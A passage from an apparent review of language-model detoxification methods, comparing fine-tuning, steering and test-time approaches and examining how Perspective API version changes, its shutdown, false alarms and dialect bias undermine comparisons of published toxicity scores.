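On Falcon, steering removed toxicity as well as the best fine-tuning did and clearly better than reinforcement learning, so the ranking from Llama doesn't hold even for a second model of the same size. Accuracy fell on both models. Steering reduced it about as much as fine-tuning with one penalty, although critics often cite this kind of damage as a reason not to retrain. Adding the second penalty recovered more than half of the loss on Falcon and nearly half on Llama.

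Meng and colleagues also describe a case where a developer has to train a model on abusive text. Fine-tuning Llama-7B to recognise toxic Jigsaw comments raised the average toxicity of its own writing from 0.315 to 0.344. With their penalty added, toxicity fell to 0.288, and the model recognised toxic comments almost as well as it did without the penalty. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.959 with the penalty, 0.966 without it and 0.910 before training.

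### One set of training texts for many models

The other standard objection is that fine-tuning has to start again with every new model. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, try to answer it by making the training data reusable. They fine-tune GPT-2 XL on about 25,000 examples of hate speech to get a toxic version. GPT-2 XL then writes 640 short texts, with each next token drawn according to

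s = log p_base − log p_toxic,

among the tokens the base model considers reasonably likely. This is steering with an anti-expert, used once to write training data. Any other model can then train on the 640 texts with the same settings.

Their explanation of why this works uses a linear approximation. If θ stands for a model's weights, then for a whole text x

s(x) ≈ (θ_base − θ_toxic) · ∇ log p_base(x).

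The gradient on the right is the direction in which training on x would move the weights. A text therefore scores highly if training on it pushes the model away from its toxic version. The approximation holds for small changes to GPT-2 XL, so only an experiment can show that the same texts work on models with different weights.

The researchers tested four models on ToxiGen prompts, with 25 continuations each. They compared UniDetox with DExperts in its anti-expert-only form, which needed a new toxic model for each base model. The toxic rates below are Perspective's, for the groups of people covered by the hate-speech data:

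| Base model | Toxic rate, unmodified | Toxic rate, DExperts | Toxic rate, UniDetox | MMLU, unmodified | MMLU, DExperts | MMLU, UniDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 41% | 37% | 25% | 32.1% | 30.8% | 31.4% |
| OPT-6.7B | 68% | 44% | 13% | 34.4% | 35.4% | 30.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 44% | 11% | 17% | 39.3% | 37.9% | 34.0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 42% | 26% | 14% | 41.7% | 39.7% | 36.3% |

The texts clearly transfer, which is a good reply to the objection. Lu, Isonuma and colleagues overstate their results when they report the best detoxification on every model, because DExperts did better on Falcon. DExperts was also at a disadvantage on GPT-2 XL, where a perplexity limit kept its steering strength at 0.1, compared with 1.5 to 1.8 on the other models.

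UniDetox did more damage, however. The three larger models lost 4 to 5.5 points on MMLU, and their text became much more repetitive, with Dist-3 falling from 0.45 to 0.27 on LLaMA2-7B. The fine-tuning passes over the same 640 texts almost 40 times, which may be the reason. A lower learning rate kept most of the variety, but LLaMA2-7B's toxic rate then fell only to 35%, and its MMLU score was still down 4.4 points.

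Part of the benefit may also come from imitating GPT-2 XL, regardless of what the texts contain. Training OPT-6.7B on ordinary GPT-2 XL output lowered its toxic rate from 68% to 48%. The same training did not make LLaMA2-7B less toxic, but that model was already about as toxic as GPT-2 XL.

A more radical way to change the weights is to clean the text before the model first learns from it. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), Shao, Wang and colleagues argued that neither later training nor steering can completely suppress what a model has already learned. They use a language model to find toxic passages in the raw training data and rewrite them while preserving their meaning, again with a form of contrastive decoding. Wang and colleagues found that models of very different sizes start out equally toxic, which supports the idea that the data is the source. But they chose fine-tuning instead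 because it is hard to know beforehand what to filter out, and correcting a wrong choice means training the whole model again.

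## Whether scores from different papers can be compared

Detoxification researchers usually test only their own method and copy the results for older ones from earlier papers. Comparing the copied results with new ones is fair only if the toxicity scorer, the sampling and the fluency measure have stayed the same. But Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective, which scores toxicity, and the perplexity figures used to measure fluency have also shifted.

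### One results table in four papers

The papers on DExperts, Quark, RAD and SASA all report results for GPT-2 Large on the non-toxic subset, with 25 continuations per prompt. Each later table took over rows from an earlier one, so the same number can be followed from 2021 to 2025. Average maximum toxicity in the four papers was as follows:

| Method | DExperts paper (2021) | Quark paper (2022) | RAD paper (2023) | SASA paper (2025) |
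|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.384 | 0.327 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.376 | 0.376 |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.428 | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.314 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| PPO | – | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.218 |
| Quark | – | 0.196 | 0.196 | 0.196 |
| RAD, β = 100 | – | – | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| SASA, β = 100 | – | – | – | 0.152 |

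GPT-2 Large's score fell by 38% over those four years, although the model did not change. DExperts' score fell by 36% between the 2022 and 2023 papers, while the scores for Quark and PPO were the same in both.

According to the appendix of the RAD paper, Deng and Raffel ran the older methods' outputs through the current version of Perspective in May and June 2023 and got much lower scores. They didn't rescore PPO and Quark, but copied the 2022 scores for those two. The main text doesn't mention this exception and describes the scores as recomputed "for all baseline methods".

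Their reason is that PPO and Quark used Perspective's score as the reward during training, so training against a newer version would have produced a different model. That is true, but it is a reason to retrain the two models, or at least to mark their rows as not comparable. Rescoring Quark's existing text would also have been informative. Quark might have been at a disadvantage because it was trained against an older version of the scorer, but RAD's reward model was never trained to match Perspective's scores at all.

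The Quark paper has a milder form of the same problem, because Lu and colleagues queried Perspective between January and May 2022 but used DExperts scores from 2021.

### What Quark might have scored in 2023

The rescored rows give a rough idea of how much the exception matters. Between the old and new versions, the unmodified model kept 73% of its score, PPLM 72%, GeDi 67%, DExperts 64% and DAPT 63%. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that Quark's score had fallen in the same proportion. It would then be between

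0.196 × 0.63 ≈ 0.12 and 0.196 × 0.73 ≈ 0.14.

RAD scored 0.148 at β = 100 and 0.114 at β = 200, so Quark would be level with RAD at fairly strong steering.

The true figure could well be higher than 0.14. The factors cover the whole period from 2021 to 2023, so if Perspective was already giving lower scores by early 2022, Quark's old score needs a smaller correction. Quark may also have learned to avoid whatever the 2022 version penalised, and a different version might rate its output as more toxic.

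Toxic rates are even harder to convert. The unmodified model's rate halved, from 52.0% to 25.7%, but DExperts' rate fell to a sixth, from 12.8% to 2.1%. The cut-off at 0.5 probably explains the difference. A continuation whose score drops from 0.55 to 0.40 no longer counts as toxic, but one whose score drops from 0.95 to 0.80 still does. Lower scores therefore reduce the toxic rate much more for a method whose worst outputs are mostly borderline than for one whose worst outputs are extreme. Quark's 3.5% would become 1.7% if converted with the unmodified model's ratio, but 0.6% with DExperts' ratio.

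### Whether RAD matches retraining

Deng and Raffel's claim that RAD matches retraining is sound when RAD is compared with DAPT on toxicity, because the same version of Perspective scored both. RAD's toxicity was slightly lower than DAPT's at β = 10 (0.265 against 0.270) and much lower at higher values of β. But DAPT only trains on clean text, and the stronger claim that RAD matches the best retraining methods depends on the two rows with old scores.

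RAD and Quark look tied in the published table, where RAD at β = 50 has a toxicity of 0.183 and a perplexity of 13.06, and Quark has 0.196 and 12.47. If Quark's toxicity were really 0.12 to 0.14, RAD would need a β between 100 and 200 to match it, where interpolation gives a perplexity of roughly 14 to 15.5. RAD could still match or go below Quark's toxicity, but its text would be less fluent than Quark's. Even the perplexities are not strictly comparable, because RAD sampled from the 20 most likely tokens while Quark used nucleus sampling.

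In the same paper, Deng and Raffel also steered GPT-2 Large towards positive or negative sentiment and scored the results with a downloadable classifier whose fixed weights meant the scorer could not change. On negative prompts, Quark produced positive continuations 46.6% of the time at a perplexity of 14.54. RAD, choosing among 20 tokens, reached 43.9% at 16.7 and 48.4% at 19.23, so it would need a perplexity of about 18 to match Quark. When the goal was negative sentiment, Quark left 27.5% of continuations positive at a perplexity of 14.72. RAD's best result was 28.8%, at a perplexity of 40.1.

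This comparison also favours Quark because, as Deng and Raffel point out, Quark was trained with the same classifier that was used to score toxicity. Even allowing for that, the comparison suggests that RAD can make GPT-2 Large about as non-toxic as Quark can, but doesn't show that it does so without losing more fluency.

### The perplexities don't match either

Perspective plays no part in perplexity, which all four papers computed with GPT-2 XL. The figures for the unmodified model changed anyway:

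| Method | DExperts paper (2021) | Quark paper (2022) | RAD paper (2023) | SASA paper (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 25.45 | 11.31 | 11.31 | 6.62 |
| DExperts | 32.41 | 32.41 | 32.41 | 32.41 |
| Quark | – | 12.47 | 12.47 | 12.47 |
| RAD, β = 100 | – | – | 13.70 | 7.54 |
| SASA, β = 100 | – | – | – | 11.12 |

The unmodified model's perplexity in the toxicity experiment is 25.45 in the DExperts paper but 11.31 in the Quark paper, which complicates the comparison between the two methods. The caption of the Quark table attributes the row to the DExperts paper, and the main text gives no reason for the difference. A one-off typing error is unlikely, because the unmodified model's perplexity also dropped in the sentiment experiment, from 29.28 to 11.42.

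One possible cause is a change in how the researchers averaged perplexity. Liu and colleagues report the mean of the continuations' perplexities, which a few very odd texts can dominate. Four continuations with perplexities of 8, 8, 8 and 80 have a mean of 26. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 14. Switching procedures could produce a gap of the observed size, but this explanation is a guess.

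The mixture makes older methods look less fluent. In the 2022 and 2023 tables, DExperts' perplexity is nearly three times the unmodified model's, instead of 27% higher. RAD's apparent fluency advantage over DExperts, a perplexity of 13.70 against 32.41, depends on this mixture.

Copying scores from earlier papers can also repeat simple mistakes. The DExperts paper reports a perplexity of 45.83 for its method when steering towards positive sentiment. The Quark paper lists this score as 25.83, which looks like a mistyped digit, and the RAD paper repeats it. In this case, the error makes DExperts look more fluent than it was.

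### A table with three generations of numbers

The SASA table combines rows from all three earlier papers with new measurements, and Ko and colleagues warn that the older results may come from other versions of Perspective. Comparing some of the rows is misleading. For example, PPLM's toxicity is 0.376 and the unmodified model's is 0.327, as if PPLM made the model more toxic. In the RAD paper, where the same version of Perspective scored both, PPLM was slightly less toxic than the unmodified model.

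Fluency scores have the same problem. SASA at β = 500 and Quark have similar perplexities, 12.12 and 12.47, but SASA's is 83% above that of the unmodified model in the same experiment, while Quark's is only 10% above that of the unmodified model in its own paper.

Ko and colleagues measured the unmodified model, RAD and SASA themselves, so those rows can be compared. They are less favourable to SASA than the full table suggests. At a perplexity of about 10, RAD had an average maximum toxicity of 0.114 and SASA 0.191. SASA reached a lower minimum than RAD, 0.083 against 0.114, but at a perplexity of 12.12. On harmless prompts, RAD therefore had the better trade-off over most of the range, although SASA did better on the challenging subset with Llama-2.

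A baseline's score can change when researchers rerun it. At β = 100, RAD scored 0.148 in its own paper and 0.184 in Ko and colleagues' experiment. The likely cause is sampling, because Ko and colleagues replaced RAD's top-k sampling with nucleus sampling. Troshin and colleagues, who kept the top 20 tokens, reproduced the original result almost exactly. A more lenient scorer can't explain the difference between the first two results, because RAD's score went up while the unmodified model's went down.

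### How far Perspective moved

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how Perspective had changed. In February 2023 they rescored all of RTP, whose published scores date from before September 2020. The texts were identical, so any difference had to come from the scorer.

| | Published scores | Rescored, February 2023 |
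|---|---|---|
| Prompts labelled toxic | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Prompts labelled non-toxic | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average toxicity of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average toxicity of the original continuations | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The paper reports a 49% fall in the number of toxic prompts, although its own counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way. Scores for other attributes also changed, and "threat" changed the most, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.189 compared with 0.097 for toxicity. This distance is the average amount scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

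Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The old version gave 0.87 to a sentence opening about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and the new one gave it 0.01. "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" went from 0.84 to 0.11, and several prompts about IoT (internet-connected devices) fell from nearly 0.8 to almost zero. Scores rose for texts with swear words that the old version had missed because they were misspelt or part of a longer word. These are the most extreme cases, so they don't show that every change was an improvement. But the change depended on what a text said, so no single conversion factor can turn old scores into new ones.

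The prompt labels cause a separate problem. Many researchers score new continuations with the current version of Perspective but still sort the prompts into toxic and non-toxic by their 2020 scores. Pozzobon and colleagues tested the effect with the five models from the original RTP paper. Rescoring only the continuations made all five look less toxic, but rescoring the prompts too raised the figures again, especially for toxic prompts. Under the old labels, nearly half of the "toxic" group are prompts that the new version scores as non-toxic, and these lower the group's average.

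This problem has little effect on the non-toxic subset. Only 232 of its 77,272 prompts changed label, so a random sample of 10,000 should contain about 30 of them. The four-paper table is unreliable mainly because of how Perspective scored the continuations, and the choice of prompts contributes little.

### Changed rankings in HELM

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a public benchmark that adds new models over time. Each model had five continuations for each of 1,000 RTP prompts. HELM scored each model only when it was added, so models added in different months could have scores from different versions of Perspective.

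The benchmark was less than six months old when rescoring in April 2023 changed the toxic fraction (the share of all continuations that count as toxic) for 13 models and the resulting rank of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 improved most, from 35th place to 23rd, as its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. An Anthropic model dropped five places although its score barely moved, from 0.093 to 0.095. For the average maximum toxicity metric, 18 scores and 21 ranks changed.

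The reshuffling was less dramatic than it sounds. After rescoring, the models in 23rd and 34th place were only 0.011 apart, so a tiny change in score could move a model many places. The least toxic models stayed near the top. Most of them came from Cohere, where Pozzobon and colleagues also worked. HELM's ranking could separate the best models from the rest, but the exact order in the middle meant very little.

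HELM's figures aren't comparable with those in the detoxification papers even when both use the same version of Perspective. HELM counts identical continuations once but still divides by five, so a model that writes the same insult five times gets a toxic fraction of 20%. HELM also uses Perspective's score for the first section of a text instead of the score for the whole text.

### Rescoring the detoxification methods

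Pozzobon and colleagues compared old and new scores for unmodified GPT-2 Large and the detoxification methods PPLM, GeDi, DExperts, DAPT and UDDIA, a decoding-time method from late 2022. The UDDIA paper had taken its baseline scores from the DExperts paper. Within a few months of the UDDIA paper's publication, the method's average maximum toxicity had dropped from 0.332 to 0.236, though Jigsaw had announced nothing that would explain such a large change.

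UDDIA's score fell 29% in those months, about as much as the unmodified model's score fell between 2021 and 2023. Most of that model's fall therefore seems to have come after UDDIA was first scored, and so after Lu and colleagues scored Quark in early 2022. If so, the size of the correction in the Quark illustration is reasonable.

Rescoring also changed the gaps between methods. Relative to the others, UDDIA now looked more toxic than it had when it was published, and DAPT looked less toxic. The RAD paper's numbers show the same change for DAPT, which achieved 46% of DExperts' reduction in toxicity with the 2021 scores and 62% with the 2023 scores. DAPT, which trains on clean text, was thus better than the original table suggested, though still clearly worse than DExperts.

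The five methods that appear in both the 2021 and the 2023 tables ranked in the same order each time, with DExperts the least toxic, followed by GeDi, DAPT, PPLM and the unmodified model. Large differences between methods remained after a major change in Perspective, which is reassuring for comparisons that use one version of it throughout. The problems come mostly from combining old and new scores.

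Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs with the scores and the date of scoring, and that anyone comparing against them later rescore those outputs. If a method's outputs are not public, they advise assuming that its scores are out of date. They suggest that benchmarks such as HELM keep a fixed set of control texts and rescore it whenever a new model is added. If the control scores have changed, the benchmark should rescore every older model too. They also asked Jigsaw to number its versions and announce changes. Jigsaw had a mailing list for announcements, but warned that it could not cover every update.

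### After Perspective closes

Rescoring with Perspective will be impossible after 31 December 2026, when Jigsaw will shut down the service. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher usage limits in February 2026, and it won't help users move to another tool.

The February deadline already ruled out much of the rescoring needed for the comparisons. Testing one method at one setting on the non-toxic subset produces 250,000 continuations, and the RAD paper reports 14 settings for GPT-2 Large. Both the Quark and RAD teams thank Jigsaw for raising their API limits.

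Perspective's closure affects more than the evaluation of language models. Besides the 61 papers on that subject, the survey by Hartmann and colleagues includes 83 that tested it as a toxicity detector, 50 that used it to study online discussion, 29 that used it to filter training data and 18 critiques. The total is probably too low, because the team couldn't obtain 57 of the papers it wanted to check and later found 12 that its search had missed.

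They also saved as many scores as they could. Between 22 May and 28 August 2026 they ran 77 datasets through Perspective and obtained scores for 5.9 million texts, about 96% of the total. The release includes scores for toxicity and five narrower attributes, with the time of each query, but not the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets. Perspective doesn't report its version number, so only the query time indicates which version produced a score. If Jigsaw updated the model during those 14 weeks, the release contains scores from more than one version.

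The release includes about 198,000 scored texts from RTP, or roughly two per prompt. Researchers can compare the scores that the same sentences received in 2020, 2023 and 2026 to measure how Perspective changed. But the list of datasets doesn't include the outputs of DExperts, Quark, RAD or SASA, so researchers can't use the release to determine how a newer version of Perspective would score Quark's text.

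After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to put Quark and RAD on the same Perspective scale unless someone has already saved the scores. Nobody will be able to add a new method to the old tables either, because Perspective won't be available to score its text. It will also be impossible to repeat the original training of PPO and Quark, which both need Perspective to score each new batch of text, or of SGEAT, which used it to select training data.

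The methods can still be compared. Liu and colleagues have published their models' continuations, and other teams can generate new ones wherever the trained models or the code are available. A different scorer could be used to score all the continuations at once, which would make the scores comparable with each other even though they wouldn't match the old ones.

Hartmann and colleagues recommend human ratings where possible, or classifiers with downloadable weights and a fixed version, because these classifiers will give the same text the same score years later. They want their own release used only as a reference for historical comparisons. Switching to another company's online service could bring back the problem of scores changing over time. For example, OpenAI's free moderation tool uses a single "latest" label, and the model behind it may change.

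## Whether a lower score means less toxic text

Scoring every method's output with one fixed classifier would make the results comparable, but they could still be wrong. The classifier may flag harmless sentences and miss real abuse. A detoxification method may also learn to exploit these mistakes, lowering its score more than its toxicity. Random mistakes would only make the ranking less precise, whereas exploiting them would bias it towards the methods with the most exposure to the classifier.

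### Human ratings and automatic scores

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, checked Perspective's scores against human ratings. They detoxified a DeepMind model with 1.4 billion weights in three ways:

- Training-set filtering removes documents that Perspective scores above a threshold and trains the model from scratch on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents.
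- Output filtering generates up to four continuations and keeps the first one that a separate classifier scores below 0.01. If none passes, it keeps the one with the lowest score.
- PPLM steers the model's internal representations, as in the earlier experiments.

| Method | Toxic rate, toxic prompts | Toxic rate, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Training-set filtering, strictest | 41% | 17% |
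| Output filtering | 31% | 5% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per version. High scores had become rare, so the researchers included extra high-scoring continuations and corrected the averages for this. The average human rating fell along with the average Perspective score, and the versions ranked in nearly the same order on both, so the methods did reduce toxicity.

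Perspective scores were much less reliable for continuations scored above 0.75. People found far fewer of these toxic than expected from their scores, and the gap widened as detoxification became stronger. After strong detoxification, people judged most of them non-toxic. For toxic prompts, the rank correlation between human ratings and scores in this range fell from 0.65 for the unmodified model to 0.13 for the model trained with the strictest filter. The evidence is thin for the strongest detoxification, because only three of the rated continuations from the version with all three methods scored above 0.75.

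As toxic text becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the texts a scorer flags, even if the scorer gets no worse. Suppose it catches all toxic text and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless text. If 5% of a model's output is toxic, about 9% of the flagged texts are false alarms. If detoxification cuts the toxic share to 0.2%, about 71% of them are false alarms. At very low measured toxic rates, such as the 0.1% to 0.5% that RAD reached at high steering strength, most flagged texts may therefore be false alarms, and a further drop in the rate may mean little.

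Some of Perspective's false alarms are easy to recognise. Welbl and colleagues print seven high-scoring continuations from a strongly filtered model, including a beer description that scored 0.90 and an advert for music lessons that scored 0.95. Five of the seven contain a word such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", which starts with the same letters as a slur for Hispanic people. Those letters probably raised the scores. The 20-token limit causes similar errors when it cuts a longer word down to "ass". Perspective has changed since 2021, so its false alarms may be different today.

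### Missing context

Hartmann and colleagues object that Perspective scores a text without information about its author, its target or the message it replies to. It therefore gives the same score to a slur used as an attack and to one that members of the targeted group use among themselves. The studies they review found that it also flags replies that argue against hate speech and misses hate that takes background knowledge to recognize.

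A scorer that reads only the continuation can miss toxicity that depends on the prompt. Welbl and colleagues gave their raters the example "Poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses", where the model wrote only "in nice houses". Those words are harmless by themselves but complete an insult. A method could therefore get a good score by finishing abusive sentences with harmless words.

Hartmann and colleagues criticise Jigsaw for calibrating Perspective on a collection in which half the texts are toxic. This calibration matters more after detoxification, because the output is then even less like that collection.

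### The cost to some groups of speakers

False alarms are especially common for text that mentions minorities. In Welbl and colleagues' experiment, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the unmodified model's continuations and in 4.1% of those that Perspective scored above 0.5. With the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of continuations scoring above 0.5. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and the rest unclear.

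Filtering the training data with such a scorer also removes harmless text about these groups. The researchers measured the effect with the model's loss, the logarithm of its perplexity, on Wikipedia sentences from BOLD. Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well. Afterwards it predicted both less well, and the decline was larger for women. Among ethnic groups, the model had originally predicted text about Hispanic Americans best, but its predictions of that text worsened the most.

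Scores also vary with dialect. Perspective scored 27.9% of a sample of tweets in African American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in White-Aligned English, the researchers' term for the variety associated with white speakers. When the researchers used the tweets as prompts, the filtered model had a toxic rate of 22% for African American English and 14% for White-Aligned English. But human raters gave the continuations average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 samples each.

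*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) compared this drawback in DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and a filter that keeps the least toxic of ten continuations, all applied to GPT-2 Medium. It used harmless tweets in African American English, their equivalents in White-Aligned English, and other harmless tweets that mention minority identities. All four methods used the same Jigsaw comments for training, so DAPT's training data was comments that people had rated harmless rather than web pages.

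DAPT, PPLM and GeDi all made the model worse at predicting harmless tweets, especially those in African American English or with identity mentions. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on identity mentions. With GeDi, the gap between the dialects widened steadily as steering got stronger. Perplexity on African American English was about three times that on White-Aligned English without steering, and almost 400 times with the strongest steering shown. But GeDi's perplexity on human-written text may exaggerate the harm. At GeDi's default strength, perplexity was nearly infinite, so the main comparison used a hundredth of that strength.

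They also had crowdworkers compare each method's continuations with those of unmodified GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. The workers found every method's text less toxic than GPT-2's, and every method's except DAPT's less fluent. More than 80% found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt. With prompts in African American English, quality was lower on all measures and every method tended to change the subject. GeDi did especially badly on these prompts, and workers preferred its text for relevance only half as often as they did with prompts in White-Aligned English.

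Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the problem to the training comments and their labels. Raters unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse names the minorities it targets. A model trained on these labels learns to associate the dialect and the names with toxicity. RAD, DExperts and SASA learned from the same Jigsaw collection, so they may well have the same problem, although this experiment didn't include them. SASA may be more exposed than the others because its broad definition of toxicity includes comments that only 10% to 50% of raters marked as toxic. Xu, Pathak and colleagues discarded those comments.

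The cost of output filtering is harder to measure. Suppose a filter accepts unwanted texts with probability ε and all others with certainty. It can reduce the probability of a text by at most a factor of ε, so for a text of n tokens the loss per token rises by at most

−ln(ε)/n.

With ε = 10⁻⁸ and 500 tokens, the loss can increase by at most about 0.04, so a filter that blocked practically every text about female actors would barely change the loss on such texts. Welbl and colleagues conclude that a large increase in loss can reveal bias, but a small one can't rule it out. The usual benchmark is even less useful for detecting bias, because a model that avoids mentioning minorities triggers fewer false alarms and so scores better.

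### How close each method is to Perspective

Choosing text by its score also selects for the scorer's mistakes. Suppose two equally abusive continuations should both score 0.6, but the scorer gives one 0.7 and the other 0.4. A method that picks the lower-scoring continuation would get a score of 0.4, even though the text is no less toxic than the alternative. A second scorer with unrelated errors would give the chosen text about 0.6 on average.

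The methods differ in how much opportunity they have to do this:

| Contact with the scorer | Methods |
|---|---|
| Perspective scores trial completions for each test prompt | TIDE |
| Perspective provides the training reward | Quark, PPO |
| Perspective selects the training texts | DAPT, SGEAT, DeStein |
| Human-rated Jigsaw comments provide the training data | RAD, DExperts, GeDi, SASA |
| Only a description of toxic text | Self-debiasing, Toxification Reversal |

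The order of the middle rows is debatable. DAPT is trained only on documents with low scores and never learns what lowers a score, while RAD learns to predict ratings much like those used to train Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues list DExperts among the methods trained on labels from Perspective, but its labels came from human raters. The two overlap in that Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, supplied the comments.

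Using the scorer doesn't prove that a method exploits its mistakes. Human raters judged text from Quark and DAPT equally toxic on RTP, despite very different Perspective scores. Quark may have learned the scorer's mistakes, or its improvement may have been too rare to show up in so few ratings.

### TIDE

Test-time Iterative Detoxification via Embeddings (TIDE), the method Saglam and Kalogerias propose, is the clearest case because it consults Perspective while handling each test prompt. It leaves the model's weights and the decoding rule alone and changes the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens:

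1. The model completes the prompt, and Perspective scores the completion.
2. The software makes 8 or 16 copies of the embeddings, adds a little random noise to each, and has the model complete every copy. Perspective scores these completions too.
3. From the changes in score, the software estimates which direction lowers toxicity and moves the embeddings a fixed distance that way.
4. The process repeats until a completion scores below 0.5, for at most ten rounds.

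If X stands for the embeddings, Φ(X) for the score of the resulting completion, U_i for the random noise in copy i and μ for its size, the estimated direction of increasing toxicity is

g = (1/N) Σ [(Φ(X + μU_i) − Φ(X)) / μ] · U_i,

where N is the number of copies. The software moves against g. Suppose the original completion scores 0.8, one noisy copy scores 0.9 and another 0.5. The changes are +0.1 and −0.3, so the embeddings move away from the first copy's noise and three times as strongly towards the second's. This needs no gradients from either the model or Perspective.

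A similarity limit keeps the embeddings close to the originals. In every test, the nearest tokens were still those of the original prompt, so the wording stayed the same even though the model received slightly different embeddings.

On the challenging subset, TIDE's toxic rate was 0.2% to 0.3% on three of the four base models and 6.0% on Llama 3.1-8B. These rates partly reflect TIDE's stopping rule, because the method stops when the score falls below 0.5, the same threshold that defines the toxic rate. On GPT-2 Large, for example, TIDE and RAD at β = 75 had almost the same average maximum toxicity (0.156 and 0.159), but their toxic rates were 0.3% and 6.6%. TIDE's advantage there comes mainly from correcting the outputs that Perspective would count as toxic.

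A fair baseline for TIDE would be resampling with Perspective as the filter, at a temperature high enough to produce varied drafts. On GPT-2 Large, TIDE needs about three rounds per prompt and scores nine completions in each, so resampling could try nearly 30 drafts with the same number of scores. Saglam and Kalogerias didn't run this comparison, so it isn't clear how much searching through embeddings adds beyond repeated access to the scorer.

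### Checking with a second scorer

Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that TIDE uses its own evaluator while the other methods don't. To check the effect, they scored the same continuations with Detoxify, a downloadable toxicity classifier. They compared TIDE with RAD at the steering strength that gave the closest perplexity. The table shows average maximum toxicity on the challenging subset:

| Base model | RAD's β | TIDE, Perspective | RAD, Perspective | TIDE, Detoxify | RAD, Detoxify |
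|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 75 | 0.184 | 0.194 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 50 | 0.151 | 0.206 | 0.112 | 0.145 |
| GPT-2 Large | 50 | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.114 | 0.121 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10 | 0.144 | 0.275 | 0.091 | 0.237 |

TIDE stayed ahead on all four models when Detoxify was the scorer, so its gains don't come only from Perspective's mistakes. But on GPT-2 Large, its toxicity score was 25% below RAD's with Perspective and only 6% below with Detoxify, so most of its lead there seems to depend on the scorer. On Llama, the two methods were nearly tied with either scorer.

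The large gap between TIDE and RAD on Qwen depends on matching their perplexity, which left RAD at β = 10, the weakest setting in the experiment. At β = 75, RAD's Perspective score was 0.146, about the same as TIDE's, but its perplexity was 5.33 against TIDE's 4.20. TIDE therefore had the better trade-off on this model.

Detoxify isn't neutral either. Hartmann and colleagues point out that its training data came from three Jigsaw competitions. RAD's reward model was trained on one of the same collections, so the check may favour RAD, which would make TIDE's small remaining leads more impressive. The check also covers only average maximum toxicity. A toxic rate from Detoxify would have been more informative, because TIDE's stopping rule affects that measure most.

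### Whether rankings survive a change of scorer

Defenders of automatic scoring can reply that a scorer only needs to rank methods correctly, even if its individual judgments are unreliable. The human ratings collected by Welbl and colleagues support this when the differences between methods are large. So does the fact that five older methods kept their order when Perspective changed between 2021 and 2023.

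Troshin and colleagues tested the same idea with an open classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model that reads text in both directions. They report the "same relative results" as with Perspective. Their figures for GPT-2 Large at β = 100, choosing among 20 tokens, show how far that holds:

| Method | Average maximum toxicity, Perspective | Average maximum toxicity, RoBERTa | Toxic rate, Perspective | Toxic rate, RoBERTa |
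|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | 0.149 | 0.072 | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| RAD-Q, trained to imitate RAD | 0.160 | 0.089 | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| RAD-Q, trained on comments | 0.143 | 0.084 | 0.4% | 6.3% |

With both scorers, stronger steering lowered toxicity and the three variants stayed close together. The least toxic variant was RAD-Q trained on comments according to Perspective, but RAD according to RoBERTa. The check covered only variants of one method, so it doesn't show whether the two scorers would rank steering and fine-tuning in the same order.

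Changing the scorer changed the methods' scores much more than their ranking. RAD's average score was half as high with RoBERTa as with Perspective, but its toxic rate was ten times as high, probably because most RoBERTa scores are close to 0 or 1. A toxic rate of 0.5% therefore means little unless the reader knows which scorer was used.

Open classifiers can be at least as accurate as Perspective. Welbl and colleagues compared human ratings with scores from Perspective and from their output filter's classifier, which was trained on public comments. Their classifier matched the human ratings more closely in seven of eight settings. For the unmodified model, its correlation with human ratings was 0.59, compared with 0.49 for Perspective. If two scorers rank two methods differently, a small set of human ratings would be more useful than a third scorer trained on Jigsaw comments.

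### Language models as judges

A language model can also score toxicity by following written instructions about what counts as toxic. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two downloadable content-checking models, work this way. Hartmann and colleagues think this approach handles context better, but whoever writes the instructions decides what toxicity means. They recommend that researchers publish the instructions and settings, because changing either can change the scores as much as a new version of Perspective did.

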